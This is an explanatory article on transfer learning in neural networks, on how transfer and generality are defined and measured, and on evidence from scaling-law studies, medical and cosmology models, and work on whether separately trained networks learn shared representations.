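# Transfer learning and whether deep learning models are becoming more general

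## What transfer and generality mean and how they are measured

Transfer learning means using what a machine-learning model learned on one task to improve its performance on another. For example, a network that has learned to recognise cars usually needs fewer pictures to learn to recognise trucks. Researchers have studied the idea in artificial neural networks since the 1970s. It now underlies most of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains networks with many layers. Developers train one large network on broad data, then adapt or prompt it for many uses. These networks have clearly become better, but it is harder to say whether they have become more general, partly because people use the word "general" to mean several things.

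### Basic terms

A task pairs a kind of input with the output someone wants for it, such as an English sentence with its French translation. The source is the task or data a model learned from, and the target is the task or data it is then applied to. Wu and He (2024), in *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, describe a farmer who wants to predict the nitrogen content of sorghum from the light its leaves reflect. Labelled sorghum samples are expensive, so the farmer uses another farmer's existing maize data (the source) to help predict nitrogen in sorghum (the target).

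Transfer is the change in performance on the target caused by training on the source. It is positive if performance improves and negative if it gets worse. A Spanish speaker learning Italian already knows much of the vocabulary, but may take *burro*, the Italian word for butter, to mean donkey, as it does in Spanish.

Transfer is near when the source and target are much alike, such as maize and sorghum, and far when they share little on the surface, such as algebra and contract law. There is no agreed measure of this distance. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of transfer across tasks and languages, uses a crude substitute, sorting targets by whether they differ from the source in task, language or both. Intuition is also a poor guide to the distance. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on six negotiation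 and scheduling games, one game at a time, and tested each version on all six. Training on one game helped with others that had a similar structure, and training on one broad game with several issues to settle helped with nearly all the rest. Training on the structurally isolated games did not help with the others, although all six look similar to an outsider.

Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous and broad collection of text. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as a hospital's discharge letters. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. In one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),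 a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems.

In zero-shot use, the user asks a model to do a task, such as "translate this sentence into Welsh", without showing it any examples. With in-context learning, the prompt includes examples. For instance, the user might provide three product reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable and ask the model to mark a fourth. The examples do not change the network's internal numbers, so whatever it picked up from them is gone once they leave the prompt.

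Data are in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution if they do not. For a model trained on daytime street photographs, a photograph of a street at night is out-of-distribution.

### Four claims that "more general" can make

People who disagree about whether models are becoming more general are often making different claims. At least four are in circulation:

1. Breadth: one model covers more tasks than earlier models did.
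2. Transfer: training on task A helps task B more than it used to.
3. Correlation: scores on different tasks rise and fall together, so a model that is good at one is good at the others.
4. Novelty: the model copes with tasks unlike its training data.

Most formal definitions of generality emphasize breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define generality as the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. An earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues separated breadth from depth of performance but classified breadth only as narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this binary and proposed five levels, the highest being a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*,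 argue that reliability should count along with breadth. This seems right, since a model that succeeds at a task only one time in three can hardly be said to cover it.

Other definitions of generality emphasize novelty. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes local, broad and extreme generalization, and treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, mastering many tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, because the developers may have trained the system for each one. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) likewise quotes a definition of generalization as the "ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations".

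Generality in the sense of correlation comes from the study of human intelligence, where psychologists look for a common factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that a common factor describes the sample of test-takers and does not measure how general any one of them is.

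Each claim can hold without the others. Suppose a company trains one network on the exam papers of forty professions, and the network learns a separate set of tricks for each. The network has breadth, but there is no transfer, because the dentistry papers did nothing for its law score. It also cannot cope with novelty, because it fails the exam of a forty-first profession. Now suppose the company doubles the data for every profession each year. Dentistry and law scores will be closely correlated across versions, still without any transfer, because the added data raises both.

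Conversely, a system can transfer well or handle novel problems without being broad. A network that reads Cyrillic handwriting might learn Greek handwriting in half the usual time, which is strong transfer, but be useless for anything except handwriting. Similarly, a program might solve grid puzzles whose rules its developers had never seen, but be unable to do anything else.

Whether breadth or transfer matters depends on what someone wants to know. Breadth is probably enough to predict which jobs a model can do next year. But a developer who hopes that cheap, checkable maths training will improve a model's legal advice is relying on transfer.

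### Generality and capability

A new model that beats its predecessor on every task the predecessor could already do is more capable, but those results don't show that it is more general, in the sense of being able to learn more kinds of thing. Similarly, a cardiologist knows far more than a six-year-old, but both can learn a language, a card game or the way home from a new house. Medical school made the cardiologist more capable but left their generality roughly the same.

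Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turned this distinction into a measurement. They order test questions by difficulty and plot an agent's success rate at each level. Capability is the area under that curve, and generality depends on the curve's shape. An agent that solves every question up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a curve that drops straight down, and it gets the maximum generality score even if the drop comes early. An agent that fails some questions at every level of difficulty gets a low generality score.

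Their worked example has two agents with the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. The first answers easy questions reliably, but its performance drops sharply as they get harder. The second gets every question in one of four subject areas wrong, so it fails some questions at every level of difficulty. On this account, the first is more general. Judging generality by how evenly each agent scored across the six tasks would reverse the ranking. The second agent's scores are much more even (a variance of 0.016 against 0.203) because its failures happen to be spread over several tasks.

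The weakness of this way of measuring generality is its scale of difficulty. A program that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly but cannot tell a cat from a dog seems very uneven if "difficult" means difficult for people, but it may seem less so if difficulty means the computing resources a problem takes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of difficulty function now plays a prominent role. No choice is obviously correct for comparing people with machines.

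A second complication is that the range of tasks a system can already do may differ from the range it can learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only skills that their subjects already had, whereas Chollet's definition is about acquiring new ones. Engineers can train much the same neural network design on text, images or protein sequences, so the design is very general. But showing that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar skill during use requires separate evidence.

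### Measuring transfer

The transfer ratio is the gain on task B from training on task A, divided by the gain on B from the same amount of training directly on B.

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions in task B correctly. Training it directly on B lifts the score to 60%. A fresh copy of the original model gets the same amount of training on A instead, and then scores 45% on B. The ratio is

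(45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 5 / 20 = 0.25

so training on A bought a quarter of what direct training would have bought. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a ratio of 1 means that A was as good as the real thing. If the copy had dropped to 38%, the ratio would be −0.1, which is negative transfer.

To test whether transfer is growing, a researcher would compute the ratio for an older model and a newer one, but a higher ratio may not mean more transfer. Suppose the newer model starts at 90% on B, direct training takes it to 92%, and training on A takes it to 91%. The ratio is now 0.5, twice what it was. But on a test of 200 questions, one percentage point is two questions, so the doubling could easily be luck. A small denominator can inflate the ratio, and better models tend to have small denominators because they have less left to gain. Researchers therefore need to report the raw gains alongside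 the ratio, and ideally neither model should be close to mastering B.

Published measures often divide by something else. The Transferability Index of Huan and colleagues divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain on maths, the subject of the training. This is a useful measure of how much of an improvement in maths spilled over, but it doesn't compare the spillover with the gain from training directly on the other subject. The index can also give strange values. One of their models, trained to imitate worked solutions, has an index of +741.5% for other reasoning tests. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, has +79.6%, although it scores higher on three of the four tests in that group.

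The gap results from how the gains are calculated. On ACPBench, a test of planning, the base model scored only 10.7, so the imitation-trained model's score of 69.3 counts as a relative gain of about 548%. That gain outweighs the model's losses on two of the other three tests. The denominator, the model's average gain on maths, was also small, at about 18%.

*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that its relative-gain index is also sensitive to low starting scores, but the main pattern held in a version that uses raw gains. *Donors and Recipients* measures transfer in percentage points and adds a harm rate, the share of targets that lose at least one point. The harm rate is useful because an average can hide negative transfer.

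Other measures count time saved. *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), a guide for the US Air Force, gives two formulas for pilots who practise in a simulator before they fly. Suppose students need 10 hours in the aircraft to reach a set standard without simulator practice, but only 5 hours in the aircraft if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator. Percent transfer is the share of flying time saved, (10 − 5) / 10, or 50%. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the flying hours saved divided by the simulator hours spent, 5 / 5 = 1, so each simulator hour replaced one flying hour. Percent transfer doesn't account for simulator time, so it would still be 50% if the students had spent 100 hours in the simulator.

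Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, found that most of the methods they surveyed ignored the time spent on the source task in this way. That is fair if the source training has already happened and costs nothing to reuse. It is misleading if someone is deciding whether to pay for it. They also list several things transfer might improve on the target task: the starting score, the final score, the total reward collected along the way, and the time needed to reach a set level. These can disagree, since a model can begin well ahead and finish level. (Taylor and Stone use the name "transfer ratio" for yet another quantity, the proportional increase in total reward on the target task, which is not comparable with the 0.25 above.)

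Measuring transfer by training time can also give a different result from measuring it by score. In the example with the ratio of 0.25, direct training on B might have produced the first five points in its first tenth, because learning curves are usually steep at the start. Training on A would then have replaced a tenth of the direct training, not a quarter.

All of these measures need a comparison, and a rising score on B does not provide one. Suppose a developer's model scores 40% on a contract-law test, and next year's model, after much more maths training, scores 60%. The developer may also have added legal text to the training data, made the network larger, or used a better harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a test. Test questions or close copies of them may also have got into the training data, which is called contamination. Any of these other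 changes could produce the whole gain without any transfer from maths.

Payne's design deals with this problem by including a control group of students who skip the simulator but otherwise receive the same training. Neural networks allow a closer comparison than pilots do, because a researcher can copy a network exactly and train only one copy on maths. But hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a leading model twice, once with the maths and once without, so controlled experiments mostly use small models or the later stages of training. Comparisons between successive flagship models usually have no control, even though those are the models people most want to know about.

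### From rectangles to pretrained models

The study of transfer began with people. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had volunteers practise estimating the areas of rectangles and then tested them on other areas. The improvement carried over only partly, and it was nearly always smaller when the shape was different. They concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share identical elements, such as an idea or habit that both require, and they doubted that people have a general power of observation that can be trained.

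Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi studied transfer in neural networks in 1976. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) describes experiments from the next two years on images of letters. An untrained network needed 12 teaching steps to learn E, F and T, while one that had already learned A, B and T needed 3. Learning A, B and T had also taken 3 steps, so learning both sets took 6 in total, half as many as learning E, F and T from scratch. The experiments also showed negative transfer, since A and B took 2 steps to learn from scratch but 8 after E and F.

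*Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* (Pratt, 1992) reported that networks that started from a related network's connection strengths learned significantly faster than networks that started from random ones. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) still described learning one task at a time as the standard method. Caruana trained a single network to predict steering direction on a simulated road along with eight side tasks, such as locating the road's edges, using one shared layer. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best single-task network and 28% lower than that of the average single-task network, with the same training examples.

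Well into the 2010s, researchers usually trained a separate model for each task. Vision researchers then began to build on networks already trained on large photo collections, and language researchers followed with networks pretrained on text. At first, the main attraction of pretraining was that a new task needed far fewer labelled examples. By 2020, a single language model could attempt many tasks from a prompt alone.

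## How much training data a pretrained model saves

Pretraining became popular because it reduced the number of labelled examples a task needed, so one way to measure transfer is to count how many fewer examples a pretrained model needs than a model trained from scratch. If larger pretrained models save more data than smaller ones on the same task, transfer increases with model size.

### Effective data transferred

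In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models of many sizes on Python code. Some models started with random connection strengths, while others had already been pretrained on English text. The researchers compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on Python files kept out of the training data.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" defines the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the loss of a pretrained model of the same size. One model with 40 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) was pretrained on English and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python. To match its loss, a model trained from scratch needed roughly 300 million additional characters of Python, about a thousand times what the pretrained model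 had.

Across their experiments, D_T followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Of the three constants fitted to the results, k sets the overall level, while α and β set how fast the transferred data grows with the fine-tuning data and with model size. For English to Python, k is about 19,000, α about 0.18 and β about 0.38. For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula gives about 140 million characters, half the measured figure. That error is tolerable for a law meant to cover model sizes that differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

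If a developer makes the model ten times larger, the transferred data grows by a factor of 10^0.38, or about 2.4. To get the same increase by collecting more Python, the developer would need about 130 times as much fine-tuning data, because 130^0.18 is also about 2.4.

The formula also implies that pretraining helps most when target data is scarce. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only about 1.5, so the amount of transferred data per character of Python falls as the Python dataset grows.

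Replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages raised k to about 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, but left β at 0.38. For a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, Hernandez and colleagues estimated that before any fine-tuning, pretraining on English alone was worth 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on the mixture was worth 4.1 billion. This was a gain of about ten times, but they had expected the other programming languages to help more.

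English text from the internet contains some Python, which could make the transfer look larger than it is. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether stray Python explained this result, the researchers added that much Python to the pretraining data. If it did, the effective amount should have doubled. Instead, it rose by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that most of the benefit came from English.

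### Why the exponent on size matters

The exponent β is the part of the formula most relevant to generality. If it were zero, the English text would be worth the same amount of Python at every model size. Large and small models learned from the same English text and the same Python. When Python was scarce, models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size because they had run out of data, but pretrained models kept improving as they grew. Larger models therefore got more out of the same English text when learning Python, a quite different kind of language.

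This is better evidence of growing transfer than a falling error rate on new material. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had reported that loss on unfamiliar kinds of text falls roughly in step with loss on the training text, while staying higher by a constant amount. But that comparison included no models trained from scratch on the unfamiliar text, so it could not show how much of the data such models need can be replaced by pretraining.

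Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and one network design, the transformer, which underlies most language models. Their formula fits only when target data is scarce, which they define as at most a tenth of what a model would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss. Their largest models were about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. In their formula, β is the same at all model sizes, so each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the transferred data by 2.4, with no size at which transfer suddenly accelerates.

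### Heart recordings and body scans

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) did not find the size effect when they fitted the same formula to models that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, they pretrained networks on 2.3 million recordings and measured how much data this saved on six other tasks.

Pretraining saved data on all six tasks, most of all on those closest to the source, such as diagnosing other rhythm faults. The exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59 for three such tasks, but only 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, such as a damaged valve. This fits the intuition that transfer weakens with distance, but the exponent is hard to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues took a small α to mean that source and target are close, but here the closest tasks have the largest exponents.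 An exponent above 1 also means that each extra recording adds more transferred data than the one before, the reverse of the pattern for Python, and this probably can't continue for long.

The exponent on model size was negative for all six tasks, so smaller pretrained models saved more data. This directly conflicts with the Python result, though the type of pretraining may explain part of the difference.

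Li and colleagues fitted the formula only to transformers trained on labelled recordings, with just six labels. These models began to overfit above about 10 million parameters because the labelled data ran out, so the larger ones may have learned little that was worth transferring. Transformers that learned without labels, by filling in hidden heartbeats, transferred more of what they learned. When such a model halved its avoidable loss on the source recordings, its avoidable loss on other tasks fell by about 28% on average, compared with about 8% for the label-trained transformers. In a separate test, the researchers left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, and larger models of every type did better on new tasks. Size seems to help transfer only when pretraining gives a larger network more to learn.

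Lee, Du and colleagues measured transfer among six types of body scan in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026). They trained networks to reconstruct hidden parts of a scan, then expressed transfer as an exchange rate. A coefficient of 0.5 means that 1,000 scans of the source type are worth 500 of the target type. An abdominal CT scan was worth only 0.04 of a head-and-neck PET scan, which shows metabolic activity more than anatomy. The coefficients between abdominal CT and abdominal MRI were around 0.5.

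The researchers describe transfer as strongly asymmetric, but their numbers are better evidence that it differs greatly between pairs of scan types. They give coefficients of 0.56 for transfer from abdominal CT to MRI and 0.42 for the reverse, but their breakdown of how much each scan type contributes implies 0.47 and 0.56 respectively, which makes MRI the more useful source. The same breakdown gives equal coefficients in both directions for several pairs, including 0.28 between head-and-neck CT and PET.

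The coefficients were still useful for choosing training data. Lee and colleagues used them to divide a budget of 50,000 scans among the six types, giving PET a large share because training on the other types helped so little with it. Dividing the budget in proportion to the available data gave a 58% higher loss. With 200,000 scans, the difference was only 4%. They varied the amount and mixture of data but left larger models to future work, so their experiments do not show whether transfer grows with model size.

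### Transfer between languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *ATLAS*, on human languages. It included 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer, they trained a model on equal amounts of a target language and a second language, then counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) it needed to match a model trained on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens.

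If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and would score 0. A model that needed 63 billion would score (84 − 63) / 42 = 0.5, and one that needed more than 84 billion would get a negative score. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table of languages from other training results.

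At the size tested, 2 billion parameters, adding a second language tended to interfere with the first, but less so when the two shared a script. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones, where a negative score means interference. English was the most widely useful source language, ranking among the five best for 19 of 30 target languages.

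Transfer in one direction was a poor predictor of transfer in the other, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi did not. This complicates describing tasks as near or far, because ordinary distance is the same in both directions.

Longpre and colleagues also found that each language added to a model's training slightly worsens its performance on the others, though the effect is smaller in larger models. Covering four times as many languages without losing performance on any of them requires a model about 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total. That is 32% less data per language, so the model does learn something about each language from the others.

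The smaller penalty in larger models is evidence of breadth, but not necessarily of more transfer, because a larger network may just have room to store more languages separately. The data saved per language is better evidence of transfer, but the fitted law uses the same exponent for this saving at all model sizes, so it does not show that the saving grows with model size.

### From lower loss to better scores

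All of these measurements use loss, but users usually care whether a model gets the answer right. Researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tasks from pretraining loss, using downstream scaling laws. If these laws were reliable, a developer could train a few small models and predict how well a large one would do at, say, reading comprehension.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported scaling laws for them. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

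Small choices by the researchers could change the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection of pretraining text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Results on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, followed an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

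The 39% figure is weak evidence that larger models transfer less. A sudden jump counts as a failure of prediction even though the model has improved, and some trends may be missing only because the models were too similar. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered a narrow range of loss, but it showed one in the other study, which covered a wider range. The results from Lourie and colleagues are still good reason to doubt that a fall in loss, or a large D_T, will produce a matching gain on any particular test.

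Isik and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining data could lower a model's loss on a translation task without consistently improving its translations, as cited in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026).

### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining can also hurt performance. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million parameters, performed better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Pretrained models of that size never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed. The researchers called this ossification, to suggest that pretraining can set a network's parameters in a way that makes them adapt less well to new data. They left open whether better training settings would fix the problem and whether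 large models would behave differently.

Longpre and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models with 2 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language gave better results at first, but a model trained from scratch on that language overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. According to their fitted law, overtaking takes about 4.5 times as many tokens when the model is ten times larger. This is consistent with larger models benefiting more from pretraining, although larger models also need more data in general.

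*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining sometimes leaves a model worse after fine-tuning. The effect appeared in models of several sizes and designs. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, it is most severe, and may be unavoidable, when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched. More pretraining therefore does not necessarily make a model more general, because a developer who keeps training a small model on more text may lower its loss while making it less adaptable. The paper left open how much the effect depends on the training method. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines one part of that question, the role of the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps in which training changes a network.

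*Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (2025), a cosmology paper, shows how pretraining can save data but also mislead a network. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues trained networks to infer the properties of a simulated universe from a statistical summary of how its matter is distributed. They pretrained the networks on 22,000 simulations of the standard cosmological model, with massless neutrinos, then fine-tuned them on a smaller set of more computationally intensive simulations in which neutrinos have mass. When the summary was the power spectrum, a common choice, the pretrained network needed almost ten times fewer of the more intensive simulations to reach a given total error.

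The researchers then tried the marked power spectrum, a summary that is much more sensitive to neutrino mass. Pretraining still lowered the total error, but it worsened the estimates of neutrino mass and of σ8, which describes how strongly matter clumps together. Changes in either can leave similar traces in the data. Because neutrino mass had been zero throughout pretraining, the network learned to attribute all such traces to σ8 and had to unlearn part of this during fine-tuning.

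The network's design affected how much harm this did. The best version had a spare output, unused during pretraining, which the researchers later used for neutrino mass. Freezing the pretrained part and training only a new final part made even the total error worse than it was without pretraining. With fewer than a hundred simulations, though, freezing did about as well as the other methods.

Pretraining is safer when the source data is a rough version of the target data and includes every distinction the network will later have to make. *FastPM* (2026) describes pretraining on fast, approximate simulations of the universe before training on detailed ones. The pretrained model needed 5–15% as many detailed simulations to reach a given accuracy. Pretraining on the more accurate of the fast simulations also gave better results than training on detailed simulations alone, however many of those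 the researchers used.

### A head start or a faster rate of learning

The formula for D_T describes pretraining as giving a model a growing head start, rather than making it learn faster from each new batch of target data. Increasing the model's size multiplies the transferred data by the same factor however much Python data is available, and the exponent α is the same at every model size.

Until recently, theory had the same limitation. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, point out that most earlier results bound the error by an expression of the form

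m^(−a) + n^(−b)

where m is the number of source examples, n is the number of target examples, and a and b are positive constants. More pretraining shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. If b is 0.5, a developer has to quadruple the target data to halve the second term, whether the source contains a thousand examples or a trillion.

Fukuchi and colleagues prove that the exponent on n can improve as the amount of source data grows. Their result applies when a developer can adapt the pretrained model by inserting a small component, called an adapter, and when more source data allows a simpler adapter. Their example is a model trained to recognise beds in photographs that must then recognise them in clip art. If the two kinds of picture differ only by a simple shift in how the model represents them, the model can learn the shift from a few examples and reuse everything it learned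 about beds from the photographs.

The proof does not establish that real models meet this condition. Encouragingly, larger pretrained image networks and language models worked with shallower adapters in the researchers' experiments. It could therefore be useful to measure how large an adapter a new task requires across generations of models, since adapter size would be related to the rate of learning as well as the starting point.

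Shabanzadeh and colleagues studied a much simpler system, ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data while penalising large coefficients. They first fit a formula to the source data, then fit another to the target data with a penalty for differing from the first. Under some conditions, the error falls at a faster rate with both datasets than with either alone. For example, their equations allow the error to fall as n^(−0.8) with either dataset and as n^(−0.9) with both, where n is the amount of target data and the amount of source data grows more slowly than n. Increasing the target data a hundredfold then divides the error by about 63 instead of 40.

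This requires that the target inputs vary in far fewer ways than the source inputs, and that the source dataset be smaller than the target dataset but not too small. Language models, by contrast, usually have far more pretraining data than fine-tuning data. In the linear system, under the same condition on the inputs, training on a source dataset at least as large as the target dataset achieves the best possible rate on its own, so adding the target data doesn't improve the rate.

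A second result is more relevant to generality. When combining the datasets improves the rate, the best penalty for the source model depends only on the source data, so a developer could train one source model and reuse it for many targets without knowing them in advance. But the analysis assumes that inputs and outputs are related in the same way in the source and the target, and the cosmology network went wrong because that assumption did not hold.

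## Why learning one task can help a network with another

The usual explanation for transfer is that different tasks depend on some of the same features. A feature is a quantity a network computes from its input, such as whether a photograph contains a vertical edge or whether a sentence is a question. If a network already computes the features a new task needs, it only has to learn how to combine them.

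### A model with ten shared features

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out how much data this can save. Suppose each input is 1,000 numbers describing a house, and each task is to predict something about it, such as its price or heating bill. Every answer is a weighted sum of the same 10 features, such as size and age, plus noise. Each feature is a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers.

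Learning a task from scratch means estimating 1,000 weights, which takes on the order of 1,000 examples. If the features are already known, there are only 10 weights to estimate, which takes on the order of 10 examples.

The network first has to learn the features from source tasks. If there are T source tasks with n₁ examples each, and n₂ examples of the target task, the error on the target is at most about

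dk / (n₁T) + k / n₂

where d is the number of input dimensions (1,000) and k is the number of features (10). The first term comes from errors in the features and the second from errors in combining them. Without any source tasks, the error is about d / n₂.

With 20 source tasks of 5,000 examples each and 100 target examples, the formula gives 10,000/100,000 + 10/100 = 0.2. Learning from scratch gives 1,000/100 = 10, which is 50 times worse. These figures leave out constant factors, so only the comparison is meaningful. The first term depends on the total number of source examples, so data from every source task helps the network learn the features.

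The network loses this advantage if the new task needs an eleventh feature. No combination of the first ten can replace it, so the error eventually stops falling, no matter how many target examples there are. To find the missing feature, the network has to search the other 990 dimensions, which again takes on the order of 1,000 examples. The cosmology network in the previous section had a similar problem, because neutrino mass was zero throughout its pretraining. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the source tasks are diverse enough to cover all ten features together.

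*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) adds a condition on the amount of source data. For transfer to greatly reduce the need for target data, the number of examples used to learn the features should be much larger than k² times the number of target examples, where k is the number of features. With ten features, this means well over 100 source examples for each target example, a condition that pretrained language models easily meet.

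On this account, a network becomes more general by accumulating features until new tasks rarely need one it lacks. But the calculation assumes that the tasks share features, and researchers have to test how far this is true of real networks.

### Copying layers from one network to another

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested this one layer at a time. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the network trained on A, kept them fixed, and trained new upper layers on B's categories. If the combined network did as well as one trained only on B, the copied features were general enough for both halves.

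The first two layers, which detect simple things such as edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven lowered it further.

The higher layers' specialisation in A's categories explained only part of the drop in accuracy. As a control, the researchers copied and froze layers from network B and trained new upper layers on the same B categories. Specialisation could not do any harm because the task had not changed, but accuracy still fell when they cut the network near the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer.

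Their explanation is that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and new upper layers cannot recover this fit if the lower ones are frozen. This lost co-adaptation, as they call it, caused most of the drop in performance at layers three to five, while specialisation to the original task caused most of it at layers six and seven. A poor result from frozen layers is therefore weak evidence that two tasks have little in common.

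Transfer also worked less well when the tasks were less alike. When one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves. Even then, copied features were better than random ones, which brought accuracy close to chance once three or more layers used them.

When the copied layers were free to keep learning, the networks did 1.6% better on average than networks trained on B alone. This is surprising because B was already large, with about 645,000 photographs. Control networks that trained for just as long on B alone showed no such gain, so longer training was not the reason. But Yosinski and colleagues tested only one network design, at one size, so their results do not show whether features become more general as networks grow.

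### Whether separate networks learn the same features

If many tasks depend on the same features, networks trained separately on different data might end up with similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that this is happening. They hypothesize that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations (the lists of numbers they turn inputs into) converge on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the range a network can end up with.

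The researchers compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. The score is the average share of matches, so identical representations would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01.

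The highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two matches out of ten. But more capable language models scored higher, and among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or major differences that remain unexplained.

Researchers have since mostly tested whether similarity between networks really rises with scale. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures overstate the similarity of large networks. Larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

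Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole pattern of distances between items, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

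Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this correction can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They therefore consider convergence of the whole pattern an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had reported such convergence using a network of links that joins all the items, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared just joined items to their nearest neighbours.

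A small set of pictures can also make two models look more alike than they are. If a set contains only a few vehicles, both models will match a car with those same vehicles because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the similarity score of one vision–language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with captions about the same model of car. Pairs of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

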